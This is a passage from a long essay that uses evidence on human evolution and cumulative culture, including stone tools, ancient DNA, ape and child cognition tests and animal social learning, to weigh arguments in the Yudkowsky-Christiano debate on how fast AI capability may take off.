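A late date for complicated stone tools also does not rule out earlier cumulative culture in other materials. The anthropologist Alex Mesoudi told Scientific American that hominins may have built up knowledge of wooden structures, ropes or nets much earlier, but that these would have rotted away. *A continuous record of early human stone tool production* (Key, Williams and colleagues, 2025) found no gap in time between early African sites long enough to suggest that hominins ever forgot how to make stone tools. They may have learned from one another for millions of years without adding much to what they knew.

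If the date of 600,000 years ago is roughly right, most brain growth happened before then. *Homo heidelbergensis*, which lived at about that time, had a brain of around 1,200 millilitres, so about three-quarters of the increase since *Australopithecus* had already happened. Neanderthals later made tools that took 9 to 13 steps. The ability to build up this kind of knowledge probably existed in the common ancestor of Neanderthals and modern humans, so it is unlikely to have come from a mutation found only in *Homo sapiens*.

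### Klein's late mutation

The archaeologist Richard Klein put the decisive change much later. In *Anatomy, Behavior, and Modern Human Origins* (1995), he argued that people who looked modern behaved much like Neanderthals until about 50,000 years ago. Then, within 10,000 years, they began making undisputed art, shaping bone and ivory into standard tools, carrying stone over long distances and living in much larger numbers. Klein proposed that the cause was a change in the brain's wiring, possibly one that allowed rapid speech. *Culture, genes, and the human revolution* recounts that he later attributed it to a single genetic change.

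If true, the theory would be almost exactly the example the small-change argument needs. It also explains why behaviour could change so much when brain size did not. But Klein admitted that it can barely be tested with skulls, and he listed several finds that fit it poorly. Neanderthals in France seem to have made beads and bone tools, which he called a major puzzle. People at Katanda, in what is now the Democratic Republic of Congo, may have made barbed bone points at least 90,000 years ago. If that date was correct, he wrote, modern behaviour and modern anatomy might have appeared together.

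The list by Colagè and d'Errico allows a rough check of Klein's proposal. Of its 103 traits, 19 are dated to between 50,000 and 40,000 years ago, nearly four times the average rate over the previous 50,000 years. So there does seem to have been a burst at about the time Klein proposed, although seven of the 19 are different kinds of painting, engraving or carving. But a mutation 50,000 years ago cannot explain the 25 traits that appeared between 100,000 and 50,000 years ago, including barbed points, perforated beads, poison, fishing traps and bows and arrows.

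Moving the mutation back to 100,000 years ago does not explain why many signs of modern behaviour disappeared from African sites between 75,000 and 60,000 years ago and returned later at different times, a pattern noted in *The acheulean handaxe*. People are unlikely to have lost a useful brain mutation and then regained it. Scerri and Will (2023), in *The revolution that still isn't*, reviewed the African evidence and found no point at which a complete set of modern behaviours arrived. They also reject a steady, continent-wide build-up. Innovations came and went in different regions, and they think population size and contact between populations mattered more than any change in the brain.

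Genetic evidence also casts doubt on the idea that a mutation 50,000 years ago gave humans language, art and complex tools. The San people of southern Africa have all three, yet their ancestors began to separate from other populations well over 100,000 years ago. The mutation would have had to reach them later and then spread to everyone. That is possible if the advantage was large, but geneticists have found no convincing trace of such a sweep. The human variant of the gene FOXP2, once the favourite candidate, turned out to be much older.

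### Selection in the past 10,000 years

Humans kept evolving after culture began to develop quickly. In 2007, John Hawks and colleagues argued that adaptation had recently become about a hundred times faster than during most of human evolution. They looked for long stretches of DNA shared by many living people, a sign of a recent selective sweep. They attributed the acceleration to population growth, since a larger population has more new mutations in each generation, including useful ones.

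That reasoning is sound, but the hundredfold figure is doubtful. Recombination gradually erases the signs of old sweeps, so recent ones are easier to find, and migrations can leave similar patterns. New mutations since farming began have also had only 400 generations to spread. Even one with a 3 per cent advantage would need more than twice that long to reach everyone in a large population.

Ancient DNA lets geneticists track how common genetic variants were over time. *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia* (Akbari, Perry and colleagues, 2026), from David Reich's group at Harvard, analyzed DNA from 15,836 people who lived in Europe and the Near East over the past 18,000 years. Migration, like natural selection, changes how common variants are, so the researchers measured how closely each person was related to all the others. They then tested whether each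 variant rose or fell more consistently than ancestry could explain.

Akbari and colleagues found 479 places in the genome where selection was more than 99 per cent likely, and estimate that there are at least 3,800. The median strength of selection was 0.86 per cent, which by their formula would raise a variant from 10 per cent of the gene pool to about 33 per cent in 10,000 years. Such rapid selection can't have continued in the same direction for tens of thousands of years, or human populations would have many more fixed differences than they do. They think its direction often changed, and that new ways of life may have intensified it. This gives some support to the 2007 claim, though not to its size. The clearest effects were on immunity. Consistent selection explained only about 2 per cent of all changes in the frequency of variants.

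A contentious result from ancient DNA concerns polygenic scores, which add up the small effects of many genetic variants to predict a trait. The score that predicts intelligence test results today rose by 0.74 standard deviations per 10,000 years, with most of the rise more than 2,000 years ago. The predicted gain in intelligence is smaller, because the score accounts for only part of the variation in test results. If it accounted for a tenth, the gain would be about 0.23 standard deviations, or 3.5 IQ points. Even that assumes the variants affected early farmers as they affect people in industrial societies.

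Akbari and colleagues interpret this cautiously. There are no intelligence test scores from the Stone Age, and the variants overlap heavily with those that lower the risk of type 2 diabetes, so selection may have favoured them for reasons unrelated to thinking. The researchers found no sign of selection on the score for brain volume. They found the same trend for years of schooling, a related trait, using effects measured in East Asians, which makes an error from European migrations unlikely. Studies within families, which better separate genes from upbringing, supported this trend only weakly.

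These changes in West Eurasia cannot explain the rise of farming and cities. *Global patterns of natural selection inferred using ancient DNA* notes that people in different parts of the world developed both independently within the past 10,000 years. The people who did so in the Americas had already been separate from Eurasians for thousands of years. A new mutation would have had to occur in each place at roughly the same time, whereas a warmer, more stable climate and the slow build-up of knowledge affected many populations at once.

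The rise of industry is an even clearer case. By rough estimates, the world had about 5 million people when farming began and 800 million in 1750. It now has more than 8 billion. At the average growth rate between farming and 1750, the last tenfold increase would have taken more than 4,000 years, but it took less than 300. That is only about ten generations, in which a gene variant with a 1 per cent advantage would go from 50 per cent of the gene pool to at most 53 per cent. The steepest rise in human power therefore happened with almost no change in the brain's genetic design.

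People with brains of modern size lived for nearly 300,000 years without farming, so crossing a threshold in ability cannot have been enough to produce a sudden rise in power. Supporters of the threshold version of the small-change argument may well be right that evolution supplied the necessary ability first and that its effects took time to appear.

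## Culture that accumulates across generations

Many anthropologists think the main difference between humans and other apes is that people learn from one another and what they learn accumulates over generations. If this cumulative culture explains most of the gap, then the fourth premise of the small-change argument, which places the gain inside individual brains, is doubtful.

In 1861 the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills starved beside Cooper Creek, in the Australian interior, where the local Yandruwandha people found enough to eat. The explorers ate nardoo, a fern the Yandruwandha also ate, but did not know how to prepare it properly. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich tells many such stories in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). He argues that without the knowledge they get from others, people are not much more intelligent than apes. The stories do not fully support that claim,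 because Burke and Wills could probably have learned to prepare nardoo in a day, while a chimpanzee living with the Yandruwandha would probably never have learned.

### How culture and genes feed each other

Henrich thinks culture and genes drove each other's evolution, and that the human brain grew largely to store other people's discoveries. Once a group knows how to cook, hunt and make tools, its best learners tend to leave more children. Selection then favours larger brains and better social learning. Better learners lose less of what the group knows and add more to it, which makes learning even more valuable.

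The feedback loop between brain size and culture is hard to start. A large brain needs a lot of food, so it is worth having only if there is plenty to learn. But a group of small-brained animals has little knowledge to pass on, and an animal learning alone soon reaches the point where a larger brain isn't worth the extra food.

Henrich suggests that living on the ground got human ancestors past this point. It freed their hands and made it easier to watch others and find tools they had left behind. Predators forced them into larger groups, where some males did better by staying with one female than by fighting every rival. Lasting pairs gave children more known relatives, and so more adults to learn from and to feed them during the years their big brains took to mature. Henrich calls this story speculative. Baboons spend much of their time on the ground, in large groups and among predators,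 so those conditions can't be enough on their own.

Henrich also co-wrote *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* (2018), which describes a computer model of the loop. The model's results depend crucially on how accurately learners copy. When the simulated animals already learned mostly from one another, large brains and social learning evolved under a wide range of conditions once copying was more than about 85 per cent accurate. When they began by learning alone, which is more plausible, accuracy had to be close to 100 per cent. A fitness valley separates the two ways of learning, in which animals that rely a little on copying do worse than animals that don't copy at all. The modellers acknowledge that they set up the model to disfavour social learning, so the real valley may have been shallower.

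A valley of this kind would weaken Yudkowsky's argument that humans would have rivals by now if brains had become much harder to improve. Most species may never cross the valley, and if so, they would fall behind no matter how hard the later improvements were.

### Toddlers and apes on the same tests

If humans' main advantage over apes is learning from others, young children should beat apes on social tasks before they beat them on anything else. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) tested this in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* with 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. The apes lived in sanctuaries and care centres in Africa and Indonesia. Each participant spent three to five hours on 16 tasks, ten about physical things such as hidden food, quantities and tools, and six about other minds. The table gives the percentage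 of correct responses overall and on some of the tasks.

| Task | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68 | 68 | 59 |
| Following food as containers change places | 57 | 70 | 47 |
| Working out from a noise where food is | 85 | 61 | 56 |
| Using a stick to reach food | 23 | 74 | 38 |
| All social tasks | 74 | 36 | 33 |
| Copying a demonstrated solution | 86 | 10 | 7 |
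| Following someone's gaze | 45 | 22 | 17 |
| Gesturing to get hidden food | 72 | 74 | 73 |

The children and chimpanzees tied on the physical tasks, but the children scored twice as high on the social ones. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans have evolved special skills for living in a culture. If humans simply had greater general intelligence, the children should have been ahead by a similar amount on both kinds of task.

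Each overall result depends heavily on a single task. In the physical tests, the children would lead by about 5 points without the task of reaching food with a stick. Participants had only one attempt at that task, and chimpanzees use sticks in the wild. In the social tests, leaving out the copying task cuts the children's lead nearly in half, from 38 points to 20.

The copying score also partly reflects preference rather than ability to learn. Herrmann and colleagues later explained that children prefer to follow a demonstrator's exact method, while apes often prefer to solve the problem in their own way. The children's preference could matter a great deal for culture, because someone who copies every step will preserve useful steps even if nobody understands them.

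The tests may have been unfair to the apes. De Waal, Boesch and Horner (2008), in *Comparing Social Skills of Children and Apes*, objected that the apes had to learn from a human, while the children learned from their own species, had a parent beside them and heard spoken instructions. Herrmann's team replied that most of these differences should have affected the physical tasks as well. They had also measured reactions to strangers and new objects, and the children were shyer than the apes. The only study they knew of that directly compared human and ape demonstrators found no difference. Tomasello and Call (2008) added that there is no evidence that captive apes have fewer cognitive skills than wild ones, and some evidence that apes raised by humans have more.

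*The mismeasure of ape social cognition* argues more broadly that studies comparing apes with children routinely test the apes in cages and the children outside them, often at different ages and after different preparation. In Herrmann's study, the cages are less of a problem than the age difference, because the children also faced the experimenter through a plastic window. The chimpanzees were 10 years old on average and nearly grown, while the children were toddlers with most of their brain development ahead of them. Their tie on physical problems therefore does not show that the two species have the same talent for them. Older children do far better, but nobody knows how much of that comes from culture and how much from a maturing brain.

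Later results raise doubts about how much the tests can detect. *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals* reports that researchers have given all or part of the battery to ten more primate species and four kinds of parrot. One such study, *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, found that the monkeys performed comparably to apes. *Recent developments in parrot cognition* reports that parrots did about as well as chimpanzees on the social tasks, though often no better than chance. Monkeys have far fewer cortical neurons than chimpanzees. If the battery can barely distinguish monkeys from chimpanzees, a tie between chimpanzees and children on its physical tasks is weak evidence that chimpanzees and children have equal general intelligence.

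The children's advantage in copying is too large to dismiss, though, and it appeared before they could read or had gone to school. Herrmann and colleagues also considered another explanation for it, that humans may have evolved a general talent for imagining what they can't see. The children did better than the apes at inferring hidden causes, such as food that rattles in a cup, and another person's intention is a hidden cause too. This explanation would be closer to the new-algorithm version of the small-change argument.

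### Puzzle boxes for chimpanzees and bumblebees

Many animals have traditions, but sceptics argued that apes in the same group each reinvent the same skills rather than copy them, perhaps after noticing where others find food. On this view, only humans can copy a skill that they could not have invented alone. Two studies published in March 2024 tested that claim.

van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024), in *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, worked with 66 chimpanzees at a Zambian sanctuary. They gave each of two groups a box that worked like a vending machine. A chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, pull out a drawer against a spring, hold it open, put the ball in and push the drawer back to get peanuts. In three months, with about 75 balls lying around, none of them managed it. The boxes stayed for another eight months, and caretakers never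 found a ball inside.

The researchers then trained one female in each group, which took eight daily sessions of about 20 minutes. Within two months, 14 other chimpanzees had learned the trick, each after at least nine chances to watch it from close by. The researchers used a statistical model to compare the order of learning with who had watched whom, and estimated that ten such chances made a chimpanzee learn at least 5.6 times as fast. But one chimpanzee, Maggie, was close by for 289 successes and never learned.

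The comparison isn't perfect, because the researchers moved the boxes to the fence for the second phase and had an experimenter supply the peanuts. They also can't tell whether the chimpanzees copied the actions or only learned which objects mattered.

Bumblebees did something similar with brains of roughly a million neurons or fewer. Bridges, Royka and colleagues (2024), in *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone*, built a box in which a bee had to push a blue tab aside before it could push a red one to reach sugar water. Bees from three colonies spent 36 to 72 hours with closed boxes, and none opened one. Even the bees being trained as demonstrators would not push the blue tab until the researchers put a temporary reward under it. But 5 of 15 untrained bees learned both steps by foraging alongside a demonstrator, without a reward for the first.

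All five learners had partners that squeezed past both tabs in one movement. A bee following close behind would have squeezed through too, so it could repeat the solution without imitating anything in the human sense. Bridges and colleagues also admit that one bee in a million might solve the box alone. But bees and chimpanzees now seem to share our ability to learn from others what an individual would almost certainly never discover alone, so that ability can't by itself explain human success.

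In both experiments, though, people invented the solution and taught it to the first animal. Chimpanzees have more trouble learning harder skills. In the words of another study's title, "naïve, adult, captive chimpanzees do not socially learn how to make" sharp stone tools, even from full demonstrations. That study tested only four chimpanzees, so it is weak evidence that none could learn.

Some animal traditions also improve over time. After people moved bighorn sheep to places where earlier herds had died out, the newcomers did not migrate. According to *The growing methodological toolkit for identifying and studying social learning and culture*, their descendants migrated further over the decades and became better at reaching fresh grass higher up. In 1953 a young Japanese macaque called Imo began washing sandy sweet potatoes in a stream, and within ten years others were dipping them in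 the sea between bites, perhaps for the taste. *The evolution of the concepts of ‘primate culture’ in Western science* cites a review of 50 years of this behaviour, which concluded that the macaques have a simple form of cumulative culture.

Pairs of homing pigeons find better routes when an experienced bird repeatedly gets a new partner. *Cumulative route improvements spontaneously emerge in artificial navigators* reports the same effect in simple simulated navigators without sophisticated thought or communication. A definition of cumulative culture that includes these programs is too broad to identify what is distinctive about human culture.

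In *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative*, Morgan and Feldman (2024) argue that human culture is unique in the range of things it can contain. They considered seven other explanations and compared human culture with animal cultures and with other ways that parents influence offspring without changing their genes. They found that neither accumulation nor accurate copying is unique to humans. Humpback whale songs, for example, spread between groups and grow more complex (ASU News, *What makes human culture unique?*, 2024). But a whale's song can change for centuries and still be a song, while people keep inventing new kinds of traditions, which already include recipes, laws and proofs.

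This seems right as a description, but it doesn't explain what allows humans to do it. The likely candidates are setting new goals, combining familiar parts in new ways and reasoning by analogy, which are all abilities of individual brains. If Morgan and Feldman are right, the cultural account still needs something like the cognitive threshold it was supposed to replace.

Research since then has mostly narrowed the gap between apes and humans without closing it. Slania, Gómez-Muñoz and colleagues (2026) report evidence in *Chimpanzee culture beyond the conspicuous* that wild chimpanzees learn a broad range of behaviour by watching others. *Atypical tool and object use in wild immature chimpanzees* (2025) describes the remaining differences as ones of mechanism and scale. Humans imitate more exactly, try new things more often and spread them faster.

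### What a small improvement in copying can do

Even a difference of scale could have had large effects. Suppose one person in each generation tries to learn a skill from the last person who had it, and succeeds with probability p. Counting the inventor's generation, the skill lasts on average for 1 + p + p² + …, or 1/(1 − p), generations. That average is 10 generations if the chance of success is 90 per cent, and 20 if it is 95 per cent, because the chance of failure is halved.

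If a group invents one useful skill per generation, it will have about 10 skills at any time when copying succeeds 90 per cent of the time, and about 20 at 95 per cent. Doubling the life of each skill therefore doubles the number of skills the group has, but does not by itself produce an explosion.

The result changes if old skills lead to new ones, as string and carved wood together lead to the bow. Suppose each skill leads to 0.07 new skills per generation on average. If 90 per cent of skills are copied, the stock shrinks by 3 per cent per generation, because 10 per cent are lost and only 7 per cent are added. If 95 per cent are copied, it grows by 2 per cent. After a hundred generations, a group that started with 100 skills would have about 5 in the first case and about 720 in the second. As in Fermi's reactor, a small change has a very large effect if it moves the multiplication factor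 from just below one to just above it.

Complicated skills are especially sensitive to copying errors. If a learner must get every step right and each skilled person teaches two learners, a skill will tend to persist when each learner has more than an even chance of mastering it. At 90 per cent accuracy per step, skills of up to 6 steps meet that condition, because 0.9⁶ is 0.53 and 0.9⁷ is 0.48. At 95 per cent, the limit is 13 steps. The longest procedures for making stone tools went from 7 steps to 18 after about 600,000 years ago, and a modest improvement in copying could plausibly have caused a change of that size.

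Larger or friendlier groups could have had the same effect as better brains. If each skilled person has four learners instead of two, only one in four needs to succeed, so recipes of up to 13 steps can persist even if accuracy stays at 90 per cent per step. Henrich has argued that the reverse happened in Tasmania, where people lost some complex tools after rising seas cut them off from mainland Australia, though other researchers dispute this.

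Experiments with people broadly support these models. In a typical experiment, volunteers take turns improving a paper aeroplane or a basket, each starting from what the previous volunteers made. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study of cultural evolution* reports that such chains make more progress when participants can teach or talk, and when groups are larger or partly connected. The designs can improve even if nobody understands why they work, as long as people copy the most successful ones.

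This partly rescues the small-change argument. A slight improvement in how well individuals learn could set off growth in knowledge that eventually makes a species look entirely different. But the growth can still be slow. At 2 per cent per generation, a group's stock of skills takes 35 generations, or almost 900 years, to double. Skills also differ in difficulty, so some would begin to persist when copying was still poor and others only much later, which would spread the threshold over a long period. The resulting society knows more, but its members need only be slightly better learners than their ancestors.

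Copying can improve without a change in genes. *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* attributes early improvements to traits such as tolerance, shared attention and language, in which genes and culture probably evolved together. Later improvements, such as simplified steps and compulsory schooling, were cultural. People made copying more accurate by inventing better ways to teach, so culture could speed itself up without changes in the brain.

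### Whether such a gain can happen again

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky works through this problem as an imaginary debate. He begins with the point that the more of the Moon landing we attribute to large populations sharing knowledge, the less we can attribute to better brains. If culture explains most of it, the comparison with chimpanzees gives little reason to expect a similar gain from further improvements in brains or AI.

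His first reply is that culture and individual intelligence depend on each other. He thinks that even if engineers connected chimpanzees' brains so that skills passed directly from one to the next, the chimpanzees would probably still not understand linear algebra in a million years. Evidence from apes raised by humans partly supports him. These apes pick up some unusual skills, but none has learned more than a small fraction of what a human child learns in the same surroundings. So individual apes and humans do differ in their ability to learn, but the size of the difference is unclear, because a modest difference in learning could produce a huge difference in what an individual knows by adulthood.

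Those who doubt that AI capability will jump suddenly argue, as Vinding later did, that a species can start accumulating knowledge only once. Yudkowsky responds that humans may be only "1% over the threshold". People pass on knowledge slowly and with many errors, by talking and writing. Minds that could copy complete skills into one another, or duplicate their best thinkers by the thousand, might be as far beyond us at accumulating knowledge as we are beyond chimpanzees.

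But the first 1 per cent may have been worth more than all the rest. Yudkowsky allows that a thousand creatures with a little accumulated knowledge might outcompete a hundred million with none, but that a thousand perfect communicators might lose to a hundred million ordinary ones. In the earlier example, raising copying from 90 to 95 per cent turned decline into growth. Raising it again to 99 per cent increases that growth from 2 per cent per generation to 6, so the stock of skills doubles in 12 generations instead of 35. Later improvements may therefore be very valuable without repeating the original transformation.

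Yudkowsky's last argument in this exchange is about the printing press. If learning to communicate was the only important step, he asks, why did printing seem to bring greater gains than speech or writing had? This is decent evidence that better communication still brings gains long after people first learn to communicate, but the effect of printing is hard to separate from everything else that changed. About three centuries passed between Gutenberg's press and the start of industrialisation, and each new technology also built on a larger stock of older ones.

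He also considers a threshold of generality, beyond which a mind can understand anything that can be understood. In Greg Egan's novel *Schild's Ladder*, humans have already crossed it, so no superior intelligence is possible. Yudkowsky finds this much less convincing than the argument about communication, because many people try to learn linear algebra and fail. If such a threshold exists, humans have not reached it.

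The exchange undermines the simplest use of the comparison with chimpanzees, which attributes the whole gap between termite fishing and landing on the Moon to slightly better brains. It leaves open how much of the human advantage could arise again.

### What later evolution hides

All of this assumes that we can identify what made human culture take off by looking at humans today. The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit warns against this assumption in *We don’t understand what happened with culture enough*. People have lived in a world shaped by culture for roughly ten thousand generations, long enough for selection to adapt them to it. An unusual human trait may therefore be a result of culture rather than its cause. As an analogy, he notes that chihuahuas are much tamer than wolves, but nobody thinks that dogs exist because ancestral chihuahuas were unusually loyal.

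Herrmann's results compare the species as they are now, with toddlers scoring 86 per cent for copying and chimpanzees 10 per cent. If Henrich is right that culture favoured better learners, much of that difference may have evolved after culture was already accumulating. This possibility is a serious problem for using the results to infer evolutionary history.

Kulveit also doubts that poor copying held other primates back. In parts of a monkey's cortex, about a tenth of the neurons respond both when the monkey performs an action and when it sees another do the same. He argues that these mirror neurons already gave animals a powerful way to learn from their parents. This is less certain than he suggests, because neuroscientists still disagree about what mirror neurons do, and monkeys rarely imitate. His broader and stronger argument is that parents can influence their offspring in many ways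 besides genes, including example, hormones and the surroundings they leave behind, so it would be odd if evolution had left a large and easy gain of this kind unused for so long.

He suggests that the important event may have been the start of a second evolutionary process, in which ideas spread from brain to brain and the more useful or catchy ones survived. This process was faster than genetic evolution and led to the use of fire, symbolic language and trade. To show how abruptly it could have begun, he imagines a world where a particular string of 128 bits works as a spell that raises fitness by 50 per cent. Our ancestors might have been able to learn and repeat such a string long before anyone stumbled on it. If culture began with a discovery like that, it wasn't triggered by a change to the brain, and the genetic differences between humans and chimpanzees may partly result from brains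 adapting afterwards.

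## Why AI development may or may not repeat the pattern

The argument's fifth premise is that AI development will follow the same pattern. Forecasters would need a reason to believe this even if the biology had fully supported the small-change argument, with one slight change to an ape's brain leading to everything from handaxes to rockets, because engineers build AI for their own purposes and by different methods.

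Both sides of this dispute expect fast change by ordinary standards. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) compares two definitions of takeoff speed. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a takeoff fast if AI goes from human level to superintelligence in minutes to days, and slow if that takes decades or centuries. Christiano calls it slow if world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 per cent a year, compared with 3 or 4 per cent now, so even Christiano's slow takeoff would be an upheaval. The two sides disagree about whether somewhat weaker AI will have transformed the world before the most powerful AI arrives.

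### What evolution was selecting for

In a 2018 essay, Christiano argued that the comparison with apes fails because of what evolution was selecting for, its optimisation target. Selection on our ape ancestors favoured individuals who found food, avoided predators and raised offspring. It did not favour a talent for science, since there was no science to do, and it hardly favoured passing on knowledge, since most of the benefit went to others. A few simple changes might therefore have made those apes much better at accumulating knowledge, but selection did little to favour them. Once conditions changed and culture became an advantage, such changes could spread quickly.

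Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, compares this to a physics student who takes up abstract algebra. The student has already learned a lot of mathematics through years of physics, so they learn algebra very quickly. On a graph, their ability in algebra would leap suddenly even though their physics had improved steadily.

AI developers, by contrast, measure how useful their systems are and keep the changes that help. If a general ability to learn is valuable, Christiano expects them to build a slow, expensive and clumsy version as soon as they can, then improve it. Usefulness should then rise fairly smoothly.

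Manufacturers steadily improved graphics chips for video games, and by about 2010 researchers had found that the same chips were excellent for training neural networks, the kind of program behind most modern AI. Steady progress in gaming had given neural network researchers a sudden, unexpected gain. This fits Christiano's claim that a quality can leap when nobody is aiming at it, but it also shows that AI developers can benefit from such leaps in the technology they borrow.

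The difference in targets also affects how capable AI might become. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that people do science with a reasoning ability that evolved for survival, whereas developers could train AI specifically for research. Its conservative projection is that AI research capability would increase ten-billion-fold in the ten years after AI matches humans, an average of tenfold a year, or a doubling every three and a half months. Growth this fast would not require a single sudden jump.

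### Ngo's two questions

In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo reduced Christiano's objection to two questions. The first is whether there were simple changes that would have made chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture. The second is whether developers will continually pursue all the simple, powerful changes to their AI systems. The objection holds only if the answer to both is yes. Ngo put the chance of a yes at about 50 per cent for the first question and 30 per cent for the second, which gives the objection a 15 per cent chance of holding up if the answers are independent. But he moved only slightly towards expecting a fast takeoff, partly because he was unsure that these were the right questions.

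Ngo defined a simple change as one that moderately strong selection for culture could produce in about 100,000 years, or 4,000 generations. Maize breeders quadrupled the oil in their kernels in about 100 generations, so 4,000 should be plenty to make apes more tolerant, more attentive to one another or more inclined to copy. But if each new part of a complex mechanism takes about 1,000 generations to evolve, there is only enough time for four parts that depend on one another. The answer to Ngo's first question therefore depends on whether culture needed new mechanisms in the brain or only adjustments to what apes already had. The genetic and anatomical evidence mostly points to adjustments.

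Ngo considered three reasons why other animals lack much culture. He gave 40 per cent to the possibility that culture is not worth much until a species can copy accurately or lives in large groups. He gave 45 per cent to the possibility that culture would have been useful all along, but selection on individuals did not favour it. Speakers can deceive listeners, for example, and a listener who learns something may never return the favour. He gave the remaining 15 per cent to the possibility that cultural skills are too complicated to evolve until other abilities are in place. Only the second possibility clearly supports Christiano. In the other two, usefulness itself might rise abruptly once the necessary abilities are present, even if developers aim for it from the start.

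On the second question, Ngo's example of an oversight is the neural network. The field neglected the idea for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a 1969 book on its limitations. Ngo also suspects that nobody would have predicted huge benefits from cultural learning in apes before seeing an example of it.

Modern developers may be especially prone to such oversights because they do not design the details of their systems. They choose a training method and a goal, and an automatic process adjusts billions of numbers that nobody fully understands. The goal is usually easy to measure, such as predicting text, and developers hope that training for it will also produce the abilities they want. *My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* similarly argues that AI researchers mostly optimise for narrow stand-ins for intelligence. To that extent they resemble evolution, and abilities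 they are not measuring could improve suddenly.

The effect of an overlooked idea may also depend on when someone finds it. Suppose that the computing power used for training grows fourfold a year. An idea that makes training twice as efficient is then worth six months of progress, and one that makes it ten times as efficient is worth 20 months. If the benefit of an idea grows with computing power, the same idea might be worth six months when little computing power is available and 20 months when there is much more. Ngo thinks AI may have entered a period in which the benefit of ideas grows this way. A late discovery would then cause a larger jump than an early one, though in this example the jump would still be less than two years of progress.

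### Yudkowsky's answers in 2021

Yudkowsky accepted part of Christiano's objection in a long written exchange in September 2021. He wrote that if people aim directly at general ability, progress should look at least somewhat different from human evolution, and the first general AI will probably have a much simpler design than a chimpanzee's brain. But he did not think this meant progress would be smooth.

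His main reply was that natural selection added a fairly small number of genes to an ape and produced an animal that can work in hundreds of fields its ancestors never encountered. Designs with that property must therefore exist, whatever evolution was selecting for. *My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* reaches a similar conclusion by arguing that evolution can change a design only in small steps, so if ability rose quickly, small steps must sometimes bring large gains.

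This reply is sound, but it does not establish how large those gains were or how common such designs are. A commenter on that essay points out that selection for intelligence may have begun late. Progress could then have been continuous from that point on and still look sudden against the whole history of life.

Yudkowsky also disputed the idea that slightly worse technology should have slightly smaller effects. He argued that chimpanzees have nearly all of the human design but have not travelled a tenth of the way to the Moon. He also argued that no cryptocurrency with most of Bitcoin's ideas and a tenth of its transactions appeared a year before Bitcoin.

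The comparison with chimpanzees is misleading because the intermediate species are extinct. *Homo erectus* made handaxes, and Neanderthals made tools almost as complicated as those of early modern humans. Both species had part of the human design and some human skills. Yudkowsky has a better case if the measure is power over the world, since none of these species had much. However, *Homo sapiens* also had little for most of its history.

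Christiano answered mainly that if a slightly weaker AI would also be very valuable, somebody will build it first and sell it. He expects large jumps mainly in neglected fields. Go-playing programs improved suddenly when DeepMind, Google's AI company, put a large team on a problem that individuals and small groups had worked on before. That cannot happen in the same way once an industry is spending hundreds of billions of dollars. Yudkowsky replied that important inventions often come from parts of a field that few people are looking at. Plenty of money went into transport and weapons before the first aeroplane and the first reactor, but hardly any went into those particular designs.

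Yudkowsky and Christiano had trouble finding a bet that would settle their disagreement about sudden jumps in AI capability. In *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress*, Carl Shulman, a researcher who largely sides with Christiano, says he would change his mind if a single discovery caused a sudden drop in AI error rates on programming or competition mathematics. The discovery would have to be much bigger than the transformer, the 2017 design on which language models are built.

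In the same discussion, Yudkowsky clarified that he was not claiming a giant new algorithm arose between chimpanzees and humans. He thought the important innovation came much earlier, somewhere on the way to primates or birds, and let their brains gain more from growing. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster, then asked why the matching event in AI should still be in the future. It might already have happened, with the invention of neural networks or of backpropagation, the standard method for training them. In that case, AI developers have been scaling up the right kind of design for decades, and the step from ape to human corresponds to further scaling.

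### Returns to selection and to engineering

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky claims that the returns to selection did not diminish as humans evolved. Building on that claim, he expects each step to be easier for engineers than it was for natural selection. This argument doesn't depend on what evolution was selecting for.

Engineers can consider a whole design and plan several changes ahead, while natural selection keeps only changes that help immediately. Freely rotating wheels are very efficient but have evolved only a handful of times, because they are hard to reach through useful intermediate forms. Yudkowsky asks readers to imagine that every 2 per cent improvement in car engines had taken a thousand generations to spread, and had only a 4 per cent chance of spreading at all.

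He then supposes that engineers take 80 years to build an AI as intelligent as *Homo erectus*. He would be astonished if they needed another 90 years to reach human level, because natural selection took hundreds of millions of years to produce *Homo erectus* and less than two million more to produce modern humans. He describes human intelligence as "the icing on top of the cake that is chimpanzee intelligence".

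One possible objection is that the step from ape to human was extremely improbable, and that we see it only because we exist. Yudkowsky answers with an example in which many people each have five hours to open five locks, although each lock takes far longer than that on average. The few who succeed will have opened the locks at roughly even intervals, even if some locks are much harder than others. If intelligent life required several improbable steps, they should likewise be spread across Earth's history. With five such steps in five billion years, the chance that a particular one took less than six million years is only about 0.6 per cent, so the step from the last common ancestor to humans was probably not a freak event.

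The claim about returns is weaker, since Yudkowsky concedes that selection on brains probably intensified as hominins did more with them. If selection was ten times as strong after *Homo erectus* appeared as before, the last 1.8 million years contained nearly six times as much of it as the previous 3.2 million. The human gain might then be proportional to the amount of selection, or less than proportional. Proportional returns give no reason to expect a jump from steady effort, since each unit of effort brings the same improvement.

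Yudkowsky thinks returns cannot have fallen far, because mutations with tiny advantages rarely spread. But in a polygenic trait, selection can shift thousands of variants together, so the trait can change quickly even if each variant contributes almost nothing. A mutation's effect on the number of offspring is also different from its effect on ability. Yudkowsky allows that if everybody preferred the cleverest mate, being slightly cleverer could bring a large reproductive reward. An AI working on a scientific problem would not get that reward.

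His comparison with engineering is also hard to apply because AI has not followed the same route as human evolution. Language models wrote fluent essays long before any machine could survive in the wild as *Homo erectus* did. Yudkowsky anticipated this possibility too, writing that if engineers matched *Homo erectus* on most tasks without building anything like its brain, the remaining distance to human ability could be much longer than evolution suggests.

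### Learning that ended with each life

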